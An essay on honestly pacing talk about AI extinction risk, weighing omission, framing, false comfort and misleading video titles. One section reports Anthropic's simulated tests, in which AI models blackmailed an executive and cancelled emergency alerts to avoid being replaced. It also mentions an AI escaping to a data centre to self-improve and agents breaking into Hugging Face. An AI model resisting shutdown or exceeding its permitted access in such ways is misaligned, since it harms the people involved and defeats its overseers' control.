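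Some people conclude that respect for the listener has to be a separate limit, not one more harm to include in the calculation. Counting the aunt's refusal as a loss of ten months, or a thousand, doesn't protect her for long, because somebody can always put a higher value on survival. Philosophers call this kind of limit a side constraint. It rules out certain ways of pursuing a goal, however valuable the goal is. For example, a doctor may not enrol a patient in a trial against her will, even if the results would help thousands of others. On this view, the sister can use the calculation to decide whether to bring up AI risk, but not whether to carry on after her aunt has said no.

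An absolute limit seems wrong in extreme cases. Few people would think the aunt's wishes should prevail if telling her something she did not want to hear would certainly save everyone, including her. Most defenders of such limits could accept an exception when the danger is grave and the action is likely to prevent it. That exception would cover shouting at a passenger to get out of a burning car, but not the sister's case, because the letter she hopes for has a 0.5% chance of being written and would probably make no difference.

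## How far the message may be softened or sharpened

A speaker who goes at the listener's pace can't say everything at once. If the sister tells her aunt that AI worries her and waits to mention extinction, she is being considerate, but until then her aunt may think she is worried about scams. A speaker can also make the opposite mistake, by making a true claim sound worse than it is.

### Leaving out, putting off and misleading

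A speaker may omit something, which leaves the listener unaware of it, or delay it, meaning to say it later or as soon as the listener asks. Omission and delay are often harmless, because nobody can say everything they believe in one conversation. A speaker deceives when she gets the listener to believe something she thinks is false, even if she uses only true sentences, and this needs a much stronger justification.

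The safety researcher on the flight to California told a seatmate only about AI "misbehaving", without saying that this included an AI sneaking into a data centre in Kazakhstan to improve itself. The seatmate may have pictured a chatbot giving rude answers, but she wasn't going to act on that idea and could have asked what "misbehaving" meant, so this was probably just an omission. It would have been deception if she had asked and the researcher had said "oh, software bugs".

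A forum questioner who described their own feelings as grave asked whether to "compromise on truth" and claim to be "mildly concerned" if that would get people to care more. Telling a cashier "I'm fine" deceives nobody because nobody takes it literally, but a friend who asks how worried someone is about AI will take the answer that way. The questioner would also be using the false statement to win people over, which is harder to forgive than a fib meant to spare a tired aunt. They could gently and truthfully say, "It worries me a lot, but we needn't go into it today."

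One test is whether the listener would object on learning the speaker's full view. The woman on the plane might be startled, but she could hardly claim that a stranger owed her a forecast. A friend who heard that the speaker was "mildly concerned" and later found the speaker's posts about the end of the world could fairly complain. The test is imperfect because people sometimes resent an omission they asked for. An aunt who once said "I can't bear it" may be cross a year later that nobody told her more. Her niece can reply that she did as her aunt wished, a defence she would not have if she had lied.

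### Starting with jobs or children

Many advocates open with jobs or children because those subjects did better than extinction in tests such as the Seismic Foundation's. In *How to explain AI risk/EA concepts to family and friends*, someone estimates that explaining the risk directly will excite about 20% of people and "freak out the other 80%". Those figures look like a guess, but the fear of alarming people is common.

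Whether this opening is honest depends partly on whether the speaker cares about the smaller harm. An advocate who cares nothing about unemployment, and mentions it only because talk of extinction puts people off, is pretending. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos as JatGPT, mostly discusses AI in relation to work, and nothing suggests that she is hiding another worry. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people may be starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way" from the people she met in San Francisco.

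Most advocates are probably somewhere in between. They care about jobs but care more about extinction, so starting with jobs, as ControlAI suggests, only delays their main concern, provided they raise it eventually. They should certainly raise it before they ask for anything. Suppose the sister asks her aunt to sign a petition about chatbots and children, mainly because she hopes it will lead to safety audits that slow down superintelligence. Her aunt may support the petition for her own reasons, but if she later learned her niece's, she might well say, "So that's what it was about." The sister could prevent this by saying that she wants to protect children and is also frightened of where AI is going.

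Viewers can't ask the speaker in a video what else she thinks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, videos backed by AI safety groups don't always discuss the worst forecasts, and the Future of Life Institute alone has funded 30 projects. These videos can at least name their sponsor and its aims. The presenter doesn't have to share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* ran the episode that ControlAI paid for, leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone.

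Plex's advice in *What do I tell the people who I know* is harder to judge. Plex avoids the word "AI" so that listeners form a new mental category instead of filing the idea under science fiction. A description without the label can still be accurate, but the label would also remind listeners of what they have already read, including articles by sceptics. It is fair to choose words that prevent a misunderstanding but unfair to choose them to keep the listener's objections from coming to mind, and plex's habit could do either. In late 2026 most listeners would probably interrupt to ask, "You mean AI?", and plex would only have to say yes.

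A speaker can also be gentle while still talking about the main danger. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from 2023, praises Erik Hoel's appearance on the podcast *EconTalk*, where he explained that danger calmly and did not fall back on lesser risks. The host, Russ Roberts, had been highly sceptical but seemed largely won over. He is only one listener, though, and an unusually patient one.

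### Comfort has to be true

The Center for AI Safety advises speakers to offer some hope, and its guide lists several reasons for it. Not all of them have aged well:

- The guide mentions tests by the US AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Anthropic and OpenAI did agree to government evaluations, but voluntarily, so a speaker should check that the agreements still hold before relying on them.
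- The guide has thirty countries coordinating through AI safety institutes. The international network of institutes began in 2024 with only nine countries and the European Union. The guide may be confusing it with the thirty countries that backed an international report on AI safety.
- Calls for a treaty continue, and people can still write to their representatives. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing.

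The sister can truthfully say that some powerful people are trying to reduce the danger by calling for a treaty, but not that they have succeeded.

Even "people are working on it" could mislead, because the aunt may think this means somebody has the problem under control. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the teams working on the problem, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" for keeping superintelligence in line with human intentions. The sister should add that nobody has solved the problem.

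False comfort would calm the sister's aunt sooner, but people use comfort to decide whether they can stop worrying and whether they need to do anything. If the aunt believes that governments already control AI, she has no reason to write a letter. If she then learns that this was untrue, she will no longer trust the sister to help her make sense of the next frightening headline. When the sister has nothing reassuring to say about AI, she can still comfort her aunt by staying for supper.

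### When a true detail misleads

Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the video makers in Berkeley about a video that had flopped. It described an experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video got 10 million views.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 AI models available in 2025. In the main scenario, a model handled a company's email, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, the executive was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it more than half the time.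 DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did.

But the executive did not exist. Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and knew of no similar behaviour in real use at the time. Someone who saw only the new title could easily conclude that an AI had nearly killed a person.

Leaving out that the scenarios were simulated is a bigger problem than using the word "murder". Anthropic later used the word for the same scenarios, and the legal scholar Peter Salib wrote that nearly every model was willing to attempt "even murder", but Salib told his readers at the start that these were simulations.

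Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) has a transcript of what is almost certainly Spartz's video. The video explains that researchers had set up a "sting operation", but it also claims that they "didn't even hint" at blackmail and that the prompts were "totally neutral". Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic says it repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely and implied that no other option would protect the model's goals. To the video's credit, viewers can check its claims in a list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. Even that milder title is inaccurate, since the imaginary victim was an executive, not a researcher.

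One could defend Spartz on the grounds that a video can't inform people unless its title gets them to click. That defense holds for the people who watched, because they got at least some of the context. But probably many more people scrolled past and saw only the title.

A true detail misleads when listeners will predictably draw a false conclusion from it and the speaker leaves out the few words that would prevent this. The sister could say, "In a test with made-up people, some AI models let a man die rather than be replaced," which is alarming enough. She should also mention that the test is from 2025, because Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. For a real-world example, she could say that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

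### The charge of "doom trolling"

A warning can also mislead people about why the speaker is giving it. In June 2026 Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accused AI companies in *Dear AI Companies* of "doom trolling", or frightening the public with the harm that their own products might do. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies that believe their warnings must stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't believe them are making millions of people anxious to enrich a few shareholders.

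This is a strong argument against building the product, but a weaker one against the warning. If Ford's trucks were about to catch fire, their owners would want to know. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business was dangerous and concealed it, and people now blame them for that.

AI insiders face the same complaint. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that in 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but left it out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. Jacob Coxon wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Newport could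 answer that a company has a third option, to stop. An employee can't stop the company, though, and still has to choose between speaking and keeping quiet.

Newport would like companies to say that they don't intend to cause existential damage. They could say so truthfully, since hardly anyone intends it. But if the companies believe the risk is 10%, the statement would comfort people without telling them that estimate, which is what they most need to know.

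Hubinger's public support for Coxon attracted similar suspicion. Many people took it for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. This theory has some basis. An analyst told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that such attention is "what you want" before a share sale, and that a danger so large would oblige companies and governments to buy AI to defend themselves. But Peck also reports that some investors feared a backlash from the White House, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the statement might complicate the sale. It would also be strange to advertise the company by admitting that it has no plan.

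Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that AI researchers have written about this danger since the mid-2000s. So nobody invented the belief for the share sale, though some people who repeat it today may be insincere. Anthropic also planned to warn investors in its prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), but this is weak evidence of sincerity because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

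Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, because customers will assume that an AI capable of ending civilisation can handle their email. This seems right. Newport puts less weight on marketing than his phrase suggests. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said the main explanation was that people in Silicon Valley are used to talking this way. After Hubinger's post, he again suspected a quasi-religious ideology.

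These motives affect how much weight an insider's word should carry, though they don't show whether AI is dangerous. If the sister quotes Hubinger, she should mention that Hubinger works for a company that sells AI. The sister herself has no financial stake, but she may badly want someone to share her worry, and she should admit that to herself before she starts.

### Persuading and explaining

A speaker who says only true things may still be steering the listener. Häggström's readers disagreed about whether explanation is always disguised persuasion. One thought it need not be, and conceded that listeners should perhaps be equally wary of all communication, but insisted that sometimes nobody is attacking them. This reader also warned that a person who can't tell explanation from persuasion may end up attacking everyone they talk to.

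The aunt can't see her niece's intentions, so she is entitled to be wary of friendly questions. The niece can check her own intentions by asking herself whether she wants to hear the answers. If she is explaining rather than only persuading, she will think about any good reason her aunt gives to be less worried, instead of going straight to a question she already had ready.

A reader also objected to Häggström's reminder to friends that everyone faces the same risk. The reminder pressures them to agree without giving them a reason, since they don't accept that the danger is real. Häggström agreed that the remark doesn't usually help the discussion.

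*AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes how its writer, who had avoided learning to persuade people because it seemed dishonest, came to think that persuasion mostly means showing respect, giving people time to decide and letting them think alone. The writer tried this with a close friend who had worked at the AI company DeepMind. Their first exchange went badly, but in a calmer one they found that they disagreed mainly about timing. The friend expected the danger in about 30 years, or never.

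Swindlers can be excellent listeners, so these methods can work even when the speaker is wrong. The writer's suspicion that they can't is too optimistic. A respectful speaker is more likely to stay honest if she also makes her claims easy to check. The sister could give her aunt the names of a worried expert and a sceptical one.

### Speaking to people one cannot see

A campaigner addressing millions can't check what each person has understood. In another forum debate, people asked whether anyone can do mass outreach about AI without "Dark Arts", their name for manipulative persuasion. One writer thought it was possible, and proposed a message for people who rarely vote because they feel they know too little. The message was that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, that experts disagree about the danger, and that an unnecessary delay would be a much smaller mistake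 than human extinction. People could then support a halt without understanding the technology. The writer insisted on getting the message right the first time, because the first thing people hear often shapes what they think later.

A commenter doubted that people would listen to the proposal. The commenter said that many people in their less technical circles saw AI as theft from artists, and stopped listening once anyone implied that the technology had any substance. The commenter also felt that anyone who resorts to Dark Arts should "go big or go home". The writer replied that the proposal was not manipulation, since it appealed to the caution people already use in everyday life.

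The writer has the better case, because the message says that experts disagree. But it makes delay sound low-risk, whereas people like Scott Aaronson think AI might save humanity from other dangers. Someone who had supported a halt without hearing this could reasonably object later, especially if the campaign had chosen them because they didn't follow the subject. The message should add that waiting could also do serious harm.

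### Tests for honest pacing

The sister can go slowly without deceiving her aunt if she can answer yes to these questions:

1. If her aunt left the room now, would she be free of any false belief that the sister had given her? She may still know much less than the sister does. For a video, the question applies to someone who reads only the title.
2. If her aunt asked how worried she really is, would she tell her?
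3. Will she give her main reason before her aunt signs, donates or joins anything?
4. If her aunt spent ten minutes looking up the most frightening thing she said, and the most comforting, would both still seem fair?
5. Could she tell her aunt why she put things the way she did? "I started with your job because you'd mentioned it" would be fine. "I waited until your guard was down" would not.
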